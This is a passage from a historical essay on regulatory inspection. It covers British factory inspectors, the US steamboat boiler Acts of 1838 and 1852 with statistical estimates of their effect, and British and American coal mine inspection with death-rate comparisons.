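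In exchange, Parliament let owners employ children from the age of eight instead of nine. The inspectors also lost their power to try cases, and their power to make regulations passed to the Home Secretary. An owner could hardly expect a fair hearing from the inspector who had accused him, and Hutchins and Harrison think that acting as magistrates had hampered the inspectors in their main work.

Mill owners continued to use relays after the Act. After Parliament cut the day to ten hours for women and young people in 1847, some owners again used them to spread the permitted hours across a longer day. In August 1849 the Home Office told Horner that the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, thought it "inexpedient" to prosecute owners whose relays breached the letter of the Act. Horner asked whether he was to stop interfering with such mills, and Grey answered that he wouldn't restrict the inspectors'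 discretion. Horner had recommended a remedy for relays in 1841, but Parliament didn't fix a common working day for women and young people until 1850, and didn't extend it to children until 1853.

### Lenient magistrates and corruptible staff

Finding a breach was often easier than getting a court to punish it. In 1837 Horner prosecuted the Ashworths of Bolton, a reputable firm whose head belonged to the same statistical society as Horner. The owners sat beside the four magistrates, who dismissed three charges on technical grounds. They convicted on three others and imposed the minimum total fine of £3, plus £2 11s in costs. When Horner prosecuted the firm again in 1840 for employing a child under 13, he had a letter in which Henry Ashworth admitted the offence. The magistrates ruled that the breach was neither wilful nor grossly negligent, acquitted the firm and fined the child's father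 £1.

Such fines hardly deterred offenders, even where inspectors had a good chance of catching them. In the late 1830s a child old enough to work a full day earned about 4s 8d a week, so a £1 fine was little more than one child's wages for a month. Around Rochdale, the usual fine was so small that people called it the "sovereign remedy", after the gold coin worth £1. But magistrates were not uniformly lenient. At Bury in 1843 they held the owners of one mill responsible for what their overlookers had done, though the fine was still only £1.

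The inspectorate also had problems with its own staff. Cawood names eight superintendents who worked under Horner in the 1830s, and four of them got into trouble. One was slow to hand over money from fines, and another seems to have pocketed some. A third, whom the Home Secretary had already transferred twice, lost his job for taking money from mill owners, and his replacement did no work but claimed two weeks' wages. The Home Secretary, not Horner, had probably chosen many of these men. In 1837 Horner ordered his staff never to accept any part of a penalty, although the Act let a court give half of it to the person who brought the case. Later, the government agreed to pay sub-inspectors' travel costs and admit them to its pension scheme, which made them less dependent on such money.

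The inspectors were also close to the people they regulated. They paid their own travelling costs out of salaries of £1,000 and at first often stayed and dined with mill owners. Even Horner had written from Gloucestershire in 1833 that the children there looked healthy and that new laws would do harm, though what he found in Lancashire changed his mind. Horner's successor in Scotland, James Stuart, preferred informal warnings to prosecution and lobbied ministers to reduce fines that other inspectors had won. Contemporaries often suggested that bribes or friendships had influenced Stuart, but he may simply have believed in persuasion.

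The contrast between Horner and Stuart is weak evidence on strict and gentle inspection because there is no reliable count of breaches in each district. The number of recorded breaches depended on how hard the inspector looked. Cawood's account also relies heavily on Horner's own letters and reports, which naturally present his approach in a good light.

Horner got much of his information from workers. He met their campaign committees, although one Home Secretary warned the inspectors against it. In 1849 a sub-inspector named Jones visited a mill at Earby and found nothing wrong. After an anonymous tip-off the following night, he found under-age children hidden in the latrines. Before 1833, an informer usually had to give evidence in person and risk dismissal, but now a worker could send a note and leave the inspector to find the proof.

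By 1855 Horner had annoyed the owners enough that they formed an association against him, with Henry Ashworth as president, and petitioned for his removal. Grey and the Prime Minister, Lord Palmerston, refused, though Grey told Horner to moderate the language of his reports. The owners had more success in changing the law. They had been resisting the duty to fence overhead shafts, and in 1856 they persuaded Parliament to relax it, which left Horner with less to enforce.

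Horner retired in 1859, and within a month the remaining inspectors proposed that mills should stop reporting minor accidents, because the reports took up too much of the inspectors' time. Two of them, Alexander Redgrave and Robert Baker, then quarrelled for years over seniority. A Home Office inquiry censured both men in 1868, and Redgrave became chief inspector in 1878.

### Whether the prosecutions succeeded

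Historians disagree about how well the courts enforced the Acts. Cawood's account of Lancashire supports the older view that lenient magistrates frustrated the inspectors. A. E. Peacock's "The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts" (1984) argued the opposite for the years 1833 to 1855. Bartrip (1985) questioned that conclusion in *Success or failure?*, while Nardinelli (1985) offered an explanation for the success in a reply that reused Peacock's title. Peacock's rejoinder, *Factory Act Prosecutions* (1985), raised the possibility of "a hidden consensus" among them.

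Court records alone can't show whether magistrates were biased, because the conviction rate depends on which cases inspectors choose to bring. Suppose two inspectors each find 100 breaches. One prosecutes them all and wins 50 cases. The other prosecutes only the 20 clearest and wins 18. The second inspector has a conviction rate of 90%, compared with 50% for the first, but has won far fewer convictions. An inspector who expects hostile magistrates has reason to drop his doubtful cases, so the conviction rate can be high even if the magistrates are biased.

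A low rate can also mislead. In 1849 Horner complained that magistrates had supported him in only one of seven prosecutions. But the legality of relays was in dispute at the time, and seven cases are weak evidence about the rest of the period.

Even a successful prosecution might cost the offender very little. An entry in The National Archives' *Reports of Inspectors of Factories* describes the case of Mary Jones, who appeared before magistrates at Bridgend in Wales in September 1862 for employing three young people after six in the evening. She paid a £1 fine and £1 in costs, and the inspectors withdrew two of the cases in return for costs. Twenty-nine years after the 1833 Act, an offender could still be fined only the minimum it had set. An analysis that counted this as a conviction would be correct, but being convicted may have been little worse for Jones than settling.

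In an earlier article, published in 1980, on safety enforcement between 1844 and 1864, Bartrip and P. T. Fenn attributed the inspectors' reliance on persuasion largely to a shortage of staff and money. If they were right, a small number of prosecutions would be weak evidence that the inspectors sympathised with the owners.

The inspectors may have achieved more through their reports than through the courts. *British Government Inspection, 1832–1875*, a 1982 article, quotes the historian Oliver MacDonagh, who called their appointment "a step of immense, if unforeseen, consequences". They had to report to the Home Secretary at least twice a year, and newspapers printed long extracts. Hutchins and Harrison credit the inspectors' advice for the most important parts of the 1844 Act. Before 1833, Parliament had learned about the mills mostly from occasional inquiries, at which owners and campaigners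 each brought their own witnesses. Now it had officials who went back to the same mills and could explain why a particular clause didn't work.

None of this measures the effect on children. Children's share of the English cotton workforce had already fallen substantially before 1833, partly because mills could by then hire adults with factory experience. A further fall after 1833 would therefore be poor evidence that the inspectors had an effect, unless it was faster than the earlier trend or greater in the mills they visited most.

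### Which owners gained

Marvel (1977), in *Factory Regulation*, argued that owners of large steam-powered mills gained from the 1833 Act because it was harder on their water-powered rivals. A water mill stops when its stream runs low and then needs long days to catch up, while a steam mill can keep regular hours all year. If the law reduced the output of water mills, the price of cloth would rise and steam mills would profit. On this account, the Act is an example of Stigler's theory that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit.

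There is much contemporary evidence that some owners thought this way. Opponents of the 1831 bill said fixed hours would ruin water-powered woollen mills. Larger manufacturers seem to have pushed for that year's rule on night work, which made it easier to convict smaller firms that ran late. The commissioners of 1833 observed, a little cynically, that the demand for inspectors came mainly from manufacturers who wanted to restrict other people's hours.

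The Act fits the argument less well, because it let water mills make up time lost to drought or flood, at up to three extra hours a week, and gave them six months to do so. An Act designed to hurt water mills would probably have been less generous to them, though Parliament may not have passed it without the concession. The owners' campaign of 1855 doesn't refute Marvel either, since a manufacturer might welcome a limit he already met and then resist a fencing rule that cost him money.

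Even if Marvel is right about the motive, the Act could still have helped the children. Owners who kept to the legal hours had a reason to want others caught, and some petitioned Parliament for protection from competitors who used relays. These owners gave the inspectors political allies they might not have had under a purely humanitarian law, though their support was probably strongest for rules that restricted their competitors more than themselves.

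### Beyond the textile mills

Parliament extended the law to print works in 1845, then to bleaching, dyeing and lace, and to other kinds of factory in the 1860s. An Act of 1867 returned to local enforcement for small workshops, but the local sanitary authorities largely failed to inspect them, and the factory inspectors took over in 1871. The *Factory and Workshop Act 1878* consolidated the earlier statutes. According to The Peel Web, a history teaching site, it applied the factory code to all trades and banned work by children under ten.

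Workshop children had waited longer than mill children, although the harm to them was known early. In 1801 a court sentenced a man named Jouvaux to twelve months' hard labour for mistreating an apprentice. His sixteen apprentices shared two beds, and they did embroidery for so long in such awkward positions that they came close to permanent deformity. If that trial counts as the first documented harm in the workshops, the lag was 70 years, compared with 49 in the mills. The overwork was much the same in both, but workshops were small and scattered and attracted less public attention.

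The British Acts became models for other countries, some of which also copied the inspectorate. Ontario passed a Factories Act in 1884 and appointed its first three inspectors in 1887, a gap of three years compared with Britain's 31. Its inspectors relied mainly on persuasion and seldom prosecuted (Eric Tucker, *Administering Danger in the Workplace*, 1990), so their sanctions were not much more of a threat than those in Britain.

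## Steamboat boilers in the United States and a statistical test of the law

The British records show what inspectors did, but not whether fewer children came to harm. American steamboats allow a better test, because researchers have counted boiler explosions and estimated how far people travelled. Congress also passed two laws, in 1838 and 1852, with very different kinds of inspector.

A steam boiler is a closed metal container that bursts when the pressure inside exceeds what the metal can hold. Boats on the Mississippi, the Ohio and the other western rivers needed high pressure to push against strong currents. Most explosions happened at or near docks. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat stopped, while the fires kept burning. The water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened.

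### Thirty-seven years to an enforced rule

Boilers were killing people by 1816, nine years after the first American steamboat began running. Estimates of the deaths from then until 1848 range from about 2,200 to 3,270. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008), a thesis on boiler safety, notes that a committee of the British House of Commons had recommended better metals, two safety valves and a pressure test for boilers as early as 1817.

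Congress considered its first steamboat safety bill in 1824, after the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people, but ran out of time to pass it. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis, killing about 60. A House committee then drafted a stronger bill that would have required a pressure test every three months and made engineers keep the pumps running at stops. But the committee doubted that Congress knew enough to say how boats should be built, and the bill failed in 1832. A few states passed laws of their own, to little effect. A boat going from New Orleans to Pittsburgh passed through the waters of ten states, and a federal court held in 1847 that Louisiana's rules couldn't apply to such a trip.

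After the *Helen McGregor* disaster, the Treasury also paid the Franklin Institute, a society for applied science in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers exploded. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836, a team under the physicist Alexander Dallas Bache watched boiling water through a window in a small test boiler and blew up other boilers in a quarry. The team showed that water didn't break down into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler, which ruled out a popular theory that the hydrogen caused the explosions. It also showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure, and that injecting water into very hot steam lowered the pressure.

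Ignorance about why boilers exploded probably delayed the law less than the 1832 committee implied. A pressure test will reveal a weak boiler even if no one knows what causes explosions, and the committee's own bill included such a test.

In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The Senate had already passed a safety bill, and the House now agreed to one, which became law on 7 July. This fits the theory that legislatures respond to disasters, but Congress passed no safety law after the explosions of 1824 and 1830.

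The first statute, in 1838, therefore came 22 years after the first deadly explosions, but its inspectors had hardly any power. The regulatory lag was 37 years, measured to January 1853, when salaried inspectors who could order repairs started enforcing a second law on the western rivers. The lag in British textile mills was 49 years.

### Who paid the inspectors

Under the 1838 *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, an owner who needed an inspection applied to a federal judge, who appointed an inspector. The owner paid the inspector $5 for examining the hull and $5 for the boilers. The inspector had to certify whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but the Act set no method for checking this.

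Mashaw (2008), in a history of early American administration, describes what followed, drawing on an 1848 report from the Commissioner of Patents to the Senate. The judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the inspectors they appointed. Because the boats travelled long distances, owners could choose the most lenient inspector along the route, and inspectors competed for the fees. The inspectors had the same conflict of interest as auditors paid by the firms they audit, and it was worse because owners could easily find another inspector. Even a conscientious inspector would have missed a lot, since looking at a boiler without testing it under pressure was almost useless.

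The Act relied instead on severe punishment after an explosion. Crew members whose negligence caused a death faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter. In a lawsuit, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. But prosecutors brought only 18 federal cases in the Act's first ten years, while about 100 boilers exploded on the western rivers alone. Nine cases ended in conviction, and six of those defendants had their penalties wholly or partly cancelled. Juries wouldn't convict a man of manslaughter for simple carelessness, much as Becker had feared would happen with very high punishments. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages. The expected penalty was therefore small despite the severe maximum.

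Congress changed almost all of this with the Steamboat Act of 1852.

| | 1838 | 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of inspector | A judge appointed one when an owner applied | Officials appointed permanent local inspectors, under nine supervisors chosen by the president |
| Inspector's pay | $5 from the owner for each inspection | A government salary, from $200 to $2,000 a year for local inspectors |
| Boiler test | None specified | A yearly test under water pressure |
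| Engineers | Owners had to hire "skilful" ones | Inspectors examined and licensed them every year |
| Main threat | Prosecution or a lawsuit after an explosion | Loss of a certificate or licence before one |

Owners still paid $20 to $35 a year for inspection, but the money went to the Treasury, so inspectors no longer depended on owners for business. An inspector who took any other payment lost his post and could go to prison for six months.

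For the new test, the inspector filled the boiler with cold water and raised the pressure to 1.5 times its working pressure. A standard new high-pressure boiler could work at no more than 110 pounds per square inch, so it had to withstand 165. The test is fairly safe because water barely compresses, so a boiler that fails tends to leak instead of exploding. Low-pressure boilers, which were more common in the east, had to withstand a third more than their working pressure.

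The Act also made it harder to shop for a lenient inspector. Inspectors in one district couldn't cancel repairs that another district had ordered, and customs officers sent each other the names of engineers who had been refused a licence. Licensed engineers had to point out defects to the inspectors or lose their licences. This gave the inspectors better access to information than their British counterparts had.

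In 1856 the inspectors examined 1,122 steamers and licensed more than 2,500 pilots and nearly 3,000 engineers. They warned owners about violations first, and reported them for prosecution only if they continued. But they could also suspend a licence without persuading a jury, the kind of moderate sanction Braithwaite thought regulators needed. In March 1853, for example, the Cincinnati inspectors suspended pilots who hadn't sounded their bells and whistles often enough in fog before a collision.

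The Act exempted ferries and tugs, and it left boats that carried only freight under the law of 1838. Pay in some districts was too low to keep competent inspectors. Licensing may also have served the pilots as much as the passengers. According to Mark Twain, a former pilot, a new applicant needed the signatures of two licensed pilots, so the pilots' association could shut newcomers out once it had enrolled every licensed pilot. If Twain was right, the pilots had captured licensing in the way Stigler described.

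### Explosions before and after the laws

The supervising inspectors thought they had succeeded, but their figures probably overstate the fall in deaths. By their count, steamboat accidents on the western rivers killed 1,571 people in the five years before the 1852 Act and 315 in the five years after it, a fall of 80%. The earlier figure came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s were reporting nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors. Halving it to correct for this would reduce the fall to about 60%. Neither percentage allows for the growth in traffic.

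*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) made a more careful estimate. It combined a corrected list of explosions with estimates of the person-miles (one person carried one mile) that passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers each year from 1825 to 1860. Multiplying the paper's yearly rates by its person-miles gives the number of explosions and deaths, which can be grouped by whether they came before or after each of the two laws.

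| Years | Explosions | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1833–1838 | 59 | 22.9 | 279 |
| 1839–1845 | 61 | 10.4 | 77 |
| 1846–1852 | 90 | 8.2 | 101 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 2.3 | 28 |

The explosion rate fell by 72% after the second law, but it had also fallen by 55% after the first, which was weak. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, credits both Acts with a dramatic reduction. A simple before-and-after comparison can't support that claim, because boats were becoming safer anyway.

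To separate the effect of the laws from the trend, Langlois and colleagues used a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. They related the logarithm of explosions per million person-miles to the year, the average age of the boats, how crowded the boats were, and whether the 1852 Act was in force. The coefficient on the Act was −1.049. Because the outcome is a logarithm, the explosion rate was e^−1.049, or 0.35, times what it would otherwise have been, a reduction of about 65%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 34% to one of 81%. For deaths, the coefficient was −1.755, a reduction of about 83%.

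They found no statistically significant effect of the 1838 law and left the estimate out of their tables. This doesn't prove that the law did nothing, because explosions varied so much from year to year in the 1830s that a moderate effect could be hard to detect. The inspectors' leniency and the rarity of prosecutions are better reasons to think the law achieved little.

The researchers also fitted their model to the years up to 1851 and used it to project what would have happened without the second law. It projected 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles for 1853 and 0.0037 for 1860. The actual rate was 0.0022 in both years. The projected rates imply about 131 explosions over the eight years, compared with the 47 that occurred. An explosion killed about 12 people on average, so the difference comes to roughly a thousand lives.

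### Safety gains without regulation

The gap between the projected and actual rates shrank from 77% in 1853 to 42% in 1860. The actual rate was the same in both years, so the gap shrank because, in the model, boats would have kept getting safer without a law. Langlois and colleagues argue that Congress was regulating an industry that had been improving boiler safety from the beginning, largely through small changes by mechanics and boatbuilders.

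Several of these changes came shortly before 1852. A separate pump, called the "doctor", kept water flowing when the boat stopped. Glass gauges made the water level easier to see, and boilermakers replaced brittle cast-iron ends with wrought iron. Single ownership also became more common, rising from 17% of boats in 1840 to 27% in 1860, while the share with five or more owners fell by half. Someone who owned a whole boat had more to gain from training and watching its engineer. By 1842 insurers had stopped covering losses from boiler explosions, which also gave owners a financial reason to be careful.

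But progress had slowed by the time Congress acted. Between 1839–1845 and 1846–1852, the explosion rate fell by only about a fifth, and the death rate rose by almost a third, perhaps because the boats were carrying more people. If progress would have stayed this slow without the law, the projection for 1860 is too optimistic, and the law had a larger effect than the researchers estimated.

The better pumps and gauges could still account for some of the fall after 1852, and so could better knowledge. The Franklin Institute's report had influenced Congress, but its first separate printing was only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of it. In 1849 the government issued 10,000 copies of the Commissioner of Patents' report, which contained long extracts from the Institute's report.

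To check the timing, the researchers reran the regression as if the law had begun in other years. A start in 1848 showed no effect, and one in 1850 showed a smaller drop that wasn't statistically significant. Starts in 1854 and 1856 gave significant but weaker results. This favours the law as the explanation over pumps and knowledge, which spread gradually, because explosions fell from 16 in 1852 to 5 in 1853. A single year is weak evidence, though, and there were 10 explosions in 1854.

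The law and the technology may also have reduced explosions together. The Act required a steam gauge and a water supply that worked whether or not the boat was moving, and it may have prevented explosions mainly by making the remaining owners install equipment that careful owners already had.

Langlois and colleagues go further and suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation. Their regression can't show this because it contains no measure of research, and its time trend combines the effects of everything that changed gradually, from pump design to engineers' skill.

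The estimate of 65% also rests on only 36 yearly figures, eight of them from the period of the law, in a working paper marked "first draft". The paper contains at least one arithmetic error. It prints 5.31 as the result of a test of whether the pattern of explosions changed after 1851, but the sums shown beside it give about 3.9, which still passes the threshold of 2.71. More worryingly, David Denault, one of the three researchers, had reached a different conclusion a year earlier. Bernhardt reports that Denault's 1993 dissertation, the source of the data, found no provable effect of the inspection service on deaths and injuries. The result therefore seems to depend on how one models the trend. The 1852 Act probably did prevent many explosions, since the fall was large and came at the right time, but the exact percentage deserves little confidence.

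### The Evans safety guard

Both Acts also contained technical mistakes. The 1838 law required iron rods or chains in place of the ropes that connected a boat's wheel to its rudder, because rope could burn. The chains made boats so hard to steer that Congress dropped the requirement in 1843. The law also required crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, a step that may have set off explosions under some conditions.

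A worse mistake in the 1852 Act concerned an alloy that melts at a chosen temperature. Inspectors had to check that each high-pressure boiler had some of this alloy on its flues, the pipes that carried hot gas through the water. If the boiler grew too hot, the alloy was supposed to melt and let steam escape. Cadwallader Evans, an inventor in Pittsburgh, had built a device called the Evans safety guard, which used such an alloy to sense the heat and warn the engineer. The Act didn't mention the device, but the Treasury promoted it as the way to comply, and by 1855 hundreds of boats carried one.

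The Treasury had respectable reasons. Bache, who had led the Franklin Institute's experiments, believed that heat was the basic cause of explosions and that the ordinary safety valve, which responds to pressure, was defective. Thomas Haldeman, a steamboat captain who saw the *Knoxville* blow up at New Orleans in 1850, said he would stand over any boilers fitted with the guard and defy anyone to explode them. Officials also wanted a device that worked by itself, to protect against careless engineers.

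The guard apparently worked badly on the rivers. The Treasury paid chemists for several years to try to make a reliable alloy. Engineers called the guards "humbug" and tampered with them, as they had long done with safety valves. They had some reason to, because a boat that suddenly lost power in a strong current could hit the rocks or another boat. In 1859 the government prosecuted an engineer for interfering with a guard, but by the early 1860s its inspectors had quietly abandoned the device.

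Bernhardt shows that the engineers also had a professional motive for rejecting the guard, since it took away some of their control over the machinery. The guards might have prevented some accidents. Explosions were rarest in 1856 and 1857, when many boats carried guards. But the numbers are so small, three explosions in the first year and four in the second, that this could easily be chance.

The pressure test allowed builders to use any design that was strong enough, and it remained useful as designs changed. The alloy clause committed the inspectors to one mechanism, and only Congress could remove the clause. The supervising inspectors sent a committee to discuss it with Congress in 1854 and proposed a long list of amendments to the Act in 1856. Mashaw found that they were still complaining in 1860 that Congress had done nothing. The inspectors were more flexible when they assessed inventions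 themselves, and made clear that approving one device didn't rule out others that worked equally well.

### The *Sultana* and the Act of 1871

On 27 April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis, killing more than 1,100 people. Most were Union soldiers going home from Confederate prison camps. The boat had passed its inspection at St Louis two weeks earlier. Since then, a mechanic had hurriedly patched a leaking boiler at Vicksburg, and the army had put more than 2,000 people on a boat certified for 376. A yearly test couldn't detect a bad repair made afterwards, and the passenger limit had no effect unless someone enforced it at the dock.

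This one explosion killed about twice as many people as all the boiler explosions on the western rivers from 1853 to 1860. The statistical study ends in 1860, so it omits the disaster. Including 1865 would add only one explosion but would greatly weaken the law's apparent effect on deaths. The number of explosions is therefore the better measure of the inspectors' work, although passengers presumably cared more about deaths.

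Congress had acted within three months of the *Moselle* disaster but took almost six years to act after the *Sultana*. An Act of February 1871 rewrote the steamboat laws, extended licensing to captains and chief mates, and put a single supervising inspector general in charge of the service.

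## Inspection of coal mines and chemical works

The Steamboat Act of 1852 changed the inspectors' pay, powers and test all at once, so it is unclear from the fall in explosions which change mattered most. In coal mines and chemical works, it is easier to separate the effect of powers from the effect of a measurable rule. The United States gave its federal mine inspectors their powers one at a time over 59 years. Britain's alkali inspectors could use chemical analysis to check acid fumes against a numeric limit.

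### British mines from 1842

An Act of 1842 banned all women and girls, and boys under ten, from working underground in British mines. To enforce it, the government appointed one inspector, Seymour Tremenheere, for about 2,000 coal mines. Lord Londonderry, who fiercely opposed inspection, had let it be known that any inspector who went down a pit could stay there. According to *The Inspectorate*, a chapter on the history of mine inspection, Tremenheere inspected only the surface.

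Tremenheere had to rely on what people told him about whether women were working at the coalface, although anyone standing there could have seen. *Coal Mines Inspection*, a history published in 1879, reports that about 200 women still worked in the Lancashire pits in 1845. Many owners thought they had complied by giving their men a general order, and tried to blame the men for any breach. Boys needed no certificate of age. Women and girls were still working underground in South Wales as late as 1851.

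Meanwhile, explosions of firedamp, the methane that seeps out of coal, were killing dozens of miners at a time. Two government commissioners recommended safety inspection in 1846. The Miners' Association went much further in 1847, asking that no mine open without a licence from an inspector and that anyone who disobeyed an inspector be fined at least £100. Ministers opposed giving inspectors such control because they thought it would shift responsibility for safety from the owners to the government. Tremenheere also advised against compulsory powers, and said that every owner and manager he had met would welcome suggestions from a capable official.

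Parliament largely followed this advice in the Coal Mines Inspection Act of 1850. Inspectors could now go underground at any time and demand plans of the workings. They could point out a danger to the manager and report him to the Home Secretary if he didn't remove it within a reasonable time. They couldn't close the mine, and under their written instructions they were not to impose any particular method of ventilation. The fine for obstructing an inspector was £5 to £10.

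The government appointed four inspectors who knew mining well. Owners at first expected a visit and tidied up their mines, but inspectors came only after a death, and the owners soon went back to their old ways. People at the time estimated that England and Wales had 1,200 collieries, or 300 for each inspector. The estimate may have been too low, since one inspector, Joseph Dickinson, reported 740 in his district alone. At one mine per working day, he would have needed about two and a half years to see them all.

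Dickinson found one colliery near Oldham so dangerous that he did not dare suggest any improvement, and could only urge the owner to suspend work. At Workington, some miners had refused to go down before an explosion killed 35 people in 1851, but nobody had told the inspector. The inspectors did produce the first reliable count of colliery deaths, 1,062 in 1851. By 1852 there were six inspectors, and a House of Commons committee said they were too few and had too little power. It recommended doubling their number and letting them stop work where the danger was plain.

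The same committee almost repeated the mistake Americans had made with the Evans safety guard. It unanimously recommended the steam jet, which used blasts of steam to draw air through a mine, as the most powerful way to ventilate. When the inspectors tested the colliery that had impressed the committee, they found most of the draught came from the heat of its underground boiler fires. A rule on the amount of air would have been safer than a rule on the device, and engineers could already measure airflow. A survey for the government found 190,000 cubic feet a minute at one northern colliery, while Yorkshire pits would have had difficulty reaching 5,000. But mines differed so much in size and in how much gas they released that no single figure would have suited them all.

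In 1851, mines inspectors in Britain waited for a death before inspecting a mine. By 1929 there were 106 inspectors, who made 18,692 underground inspections that year (about 176 each), according to Hansard (1930), the record of parliamentary debates.

### Why British mines became safer

Accidents were still killing more than 1,000 miners a year in 1870, according to the UK Parliament's outline of the mining laws. The annual toll had not fallen since 1851, but there were many more miners by 1870. Murray and Silvestre, in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900*, report that the death rate fell by more than half in the two decades before 1872, when an Act set up something like modern inspection. The rate rose in the first few years after the Act.

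Murray and Silvestre give most of the credit for safer mines to better safety lamps, ventilating fans and winding gear. Mines had usually drawn in air with a furnace at the bottom of a shaft, but large mechanical fans gradually replaced it. By 1876, British mines had about 200 Guibal fans, the leading type. The historian Oliver MacDonagh had argued instead that closer inspection was critical. He claimed that deaths from explosions, which inspectors could prevent, fell while deaths from roof falls, which they couldn't, rose. But Murray and Silvestre cite an 1880s writer who found that the death rate from roof falls had fallen too.

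The timing fits poorly with MacDonagh's account, but dating inspection from 1872 ignores the 22 years of weaker inspection before that. The earliest inspectors visited so few mines that their visits could hardly have halved the death rate, though they might have helped by publishing what went wrong in each disaster.

Murray and Silvestre also ran a regression for France and Prussia, where they had counts of fans. More fans were associated with fewer deaths from explosions, and an 1892 German law requiring closer inspection with fewer deaths from collapsing roofs and walls. The second result makes sense because an inspector can see a missing prop. This is nearly the reverse of what MacDonagh claimed inspectors could do. The data are thin, and the Prussian fan counts come from the Ruhr alone.

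Technology and law also overlapped. Belgium made the Mueseler lamp compulsory in 1851. The lamp stayed alight in moving air, and one historian attributes much of the fall in Belgian mining deaths to it. A comparison that credits the lamp's effect only to technology would underrate the law that required it.

### American mines, one power at a time

American states began regulating coal mines in 1869, long before the federal government did. In *The Irony of Reform*, Fishback (2005) found that large coal employers narrowed these laws, weakened their enforcement and pressed for rules that officials enforced more against miners than against managers. In 1902 most states budgeted less than $2 per coal worker for inspection, in 1967 prices. This looks like the capture that Stigler described, though the companies were mostly resisting regulation, not using it against their rivals.

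The Mine Safety and Health Administration, which has inspected American mines since 1977, outlines the federal laws in its official summary, *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health*. Congress created a Bureau of Mines in 1910 to study accidents. The law, as quoted in Cry Wolf Project's *Mine Safety Act of 1910*, gave the bureau's staff no "right or authority" to inspect mines, so a mine owner could turn them away or ignore their advice. Federal inspectors gained a right of entry in 1941 but had "no power to require compliance with their recommendations" (Forbes, 1954, *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act*). Federal safety standards followed in 1947, without enforcement, and expired after a year.

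In 1952 Congress passed mandatory standards and let inspectors order miners out when danger was imminent or when an operator failed to correct a lesser violation. Operators could be penalized for defying such an order or keeping inspectors out, but not for breaking a safety standard. The Act also exempted surface mines and mines with fewer than 15 employees. Congress extended it to small underground mines in 1966. The Act of 1969 added surface mines, raised inspections of underground mines from one a year to four, and made fines mandatory for all violations. Limited enforcement had begun 42 years after the Bureau of Mines was created, and mandatory fines took 59 years.

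The death rates below come from the yearly counts in MSHA's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*. They leave out 1941 and 1952, when the law changed partway through the year.

| Years | Federal powers over coal mines in the states | Deaths per 1,000 miners, average | First year | Last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1901–1910 | None | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 1911–1940 | Research only | 2.9 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
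| 1942–1951 | Entry | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1953–1969 | Limited closure orders | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1970–1979 | Mandatory fines and four inspections a year | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The average death rate fell at every step, but it would also have fallen if mines had been getting steadily safer for other reasons. It was already down to 2.3 in 1931–1940, before inspectors had any right to enter mines, and was still 2.2 in the ten years after they gained that right. These rates are per miner rather than per hour worked, so short hours in the Depression and long hours during the war may hide some improvement in the 1940s.

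Limited closure powers have the weakest record. The death rate fell from 1.8 in 1951 to 1.3 in 1953, just after the 1952 Act, but had risen to 2.3 by 1968. The Cry Wolf Project's *Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969* summarises a study that found no decline in death rates among underground miners between 1950 and 1969. Congress had designed the 1952 Act mainly to prevent major disasters, which may not cause most mining deaths. In France in 1885, for example, firedamp explosions caused only 42 of 169 deaths in coal mines. The Act also gave operators little financial reason to follow a standard before an inspector arrived, because they could wait for a notice, correct the fault and pay nothing.

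The rate fell much more sharply after 1969, from 1.8 in 1970 to 1.0 in 1972. It kept falling after that, but part of the later decline is artificial, because from 1973 the count of miners included office workers, who have safer jobs.

Lewis-Beck and Alford (1980), in *Can Government Regulate Safety?*, tested the three main laws with an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before a law and checks whether deaths departed from it afterwards. They found that the laws of 1941 and 1969 significantly reduced the death rate, and didn't report such an effect for the 1952 law. The 1969 result agrees with the raw figures. The 1941 result is more surprising, because that law gave inspectors a right of entry but didn't force anyone to fix anything, and the death rate rose to 3.0 in 1943 before falling to 1.2 in 1949. Inspectors' findings might have given unions and state agencies something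 to act on. But the war and its end also changed how mines worked, so the result is weak evidence that entry alone saves lives.

The 1969 Act combined more visits, tougher standards and fines. A 1977 study that tried to separate their effects, summarised in the Cry Wolf Project's *Underground Coal Mining Accidents and Government Enforcement of Safety Regulations*, found that the stronger inspectorate reduced deaths and injuries, while the fines had a negligible effect. The Cry Wolf Project collects industry's failed warnings against regulation, so it has a reason to highlight studies in which regulation works, but that wouldn't explain an unfavourable finding about fines. The fines may have been too small to matter, and they are still small on average. In fiscal year 2025, MSHA issued 87,372 citations and orders across all kinds of mine and assessed $62.4 million in penalties, or about $700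 for each. Frequent, small penalties like these are almost the opposite of Becker's cheap solution of rare but severe punishment.

Critics of federal inspection have a better case against the 1977 law, which moved enforcement to the new MSHA and extended similar rules to other mines, than against the 1969 Act. The Cato Institute's *Saving Lives or Wasting Resources?* argues that no reliable evidence shows the 1977 law made mines safer. MSHA says that deaths dropped sharply under that law, but the coal death rate had already fallen by about two-thirds between 1970 and 1977, while the 1969 Act was in force.

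Safety can also be expensive. The economists Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues found that after a mining disaster, the productivity lost in the same state was worth 2.51 times as much as the gain in safety. That ratio depends on the value they put on a life, and would be lower with the higher value that a miner's family might choose.

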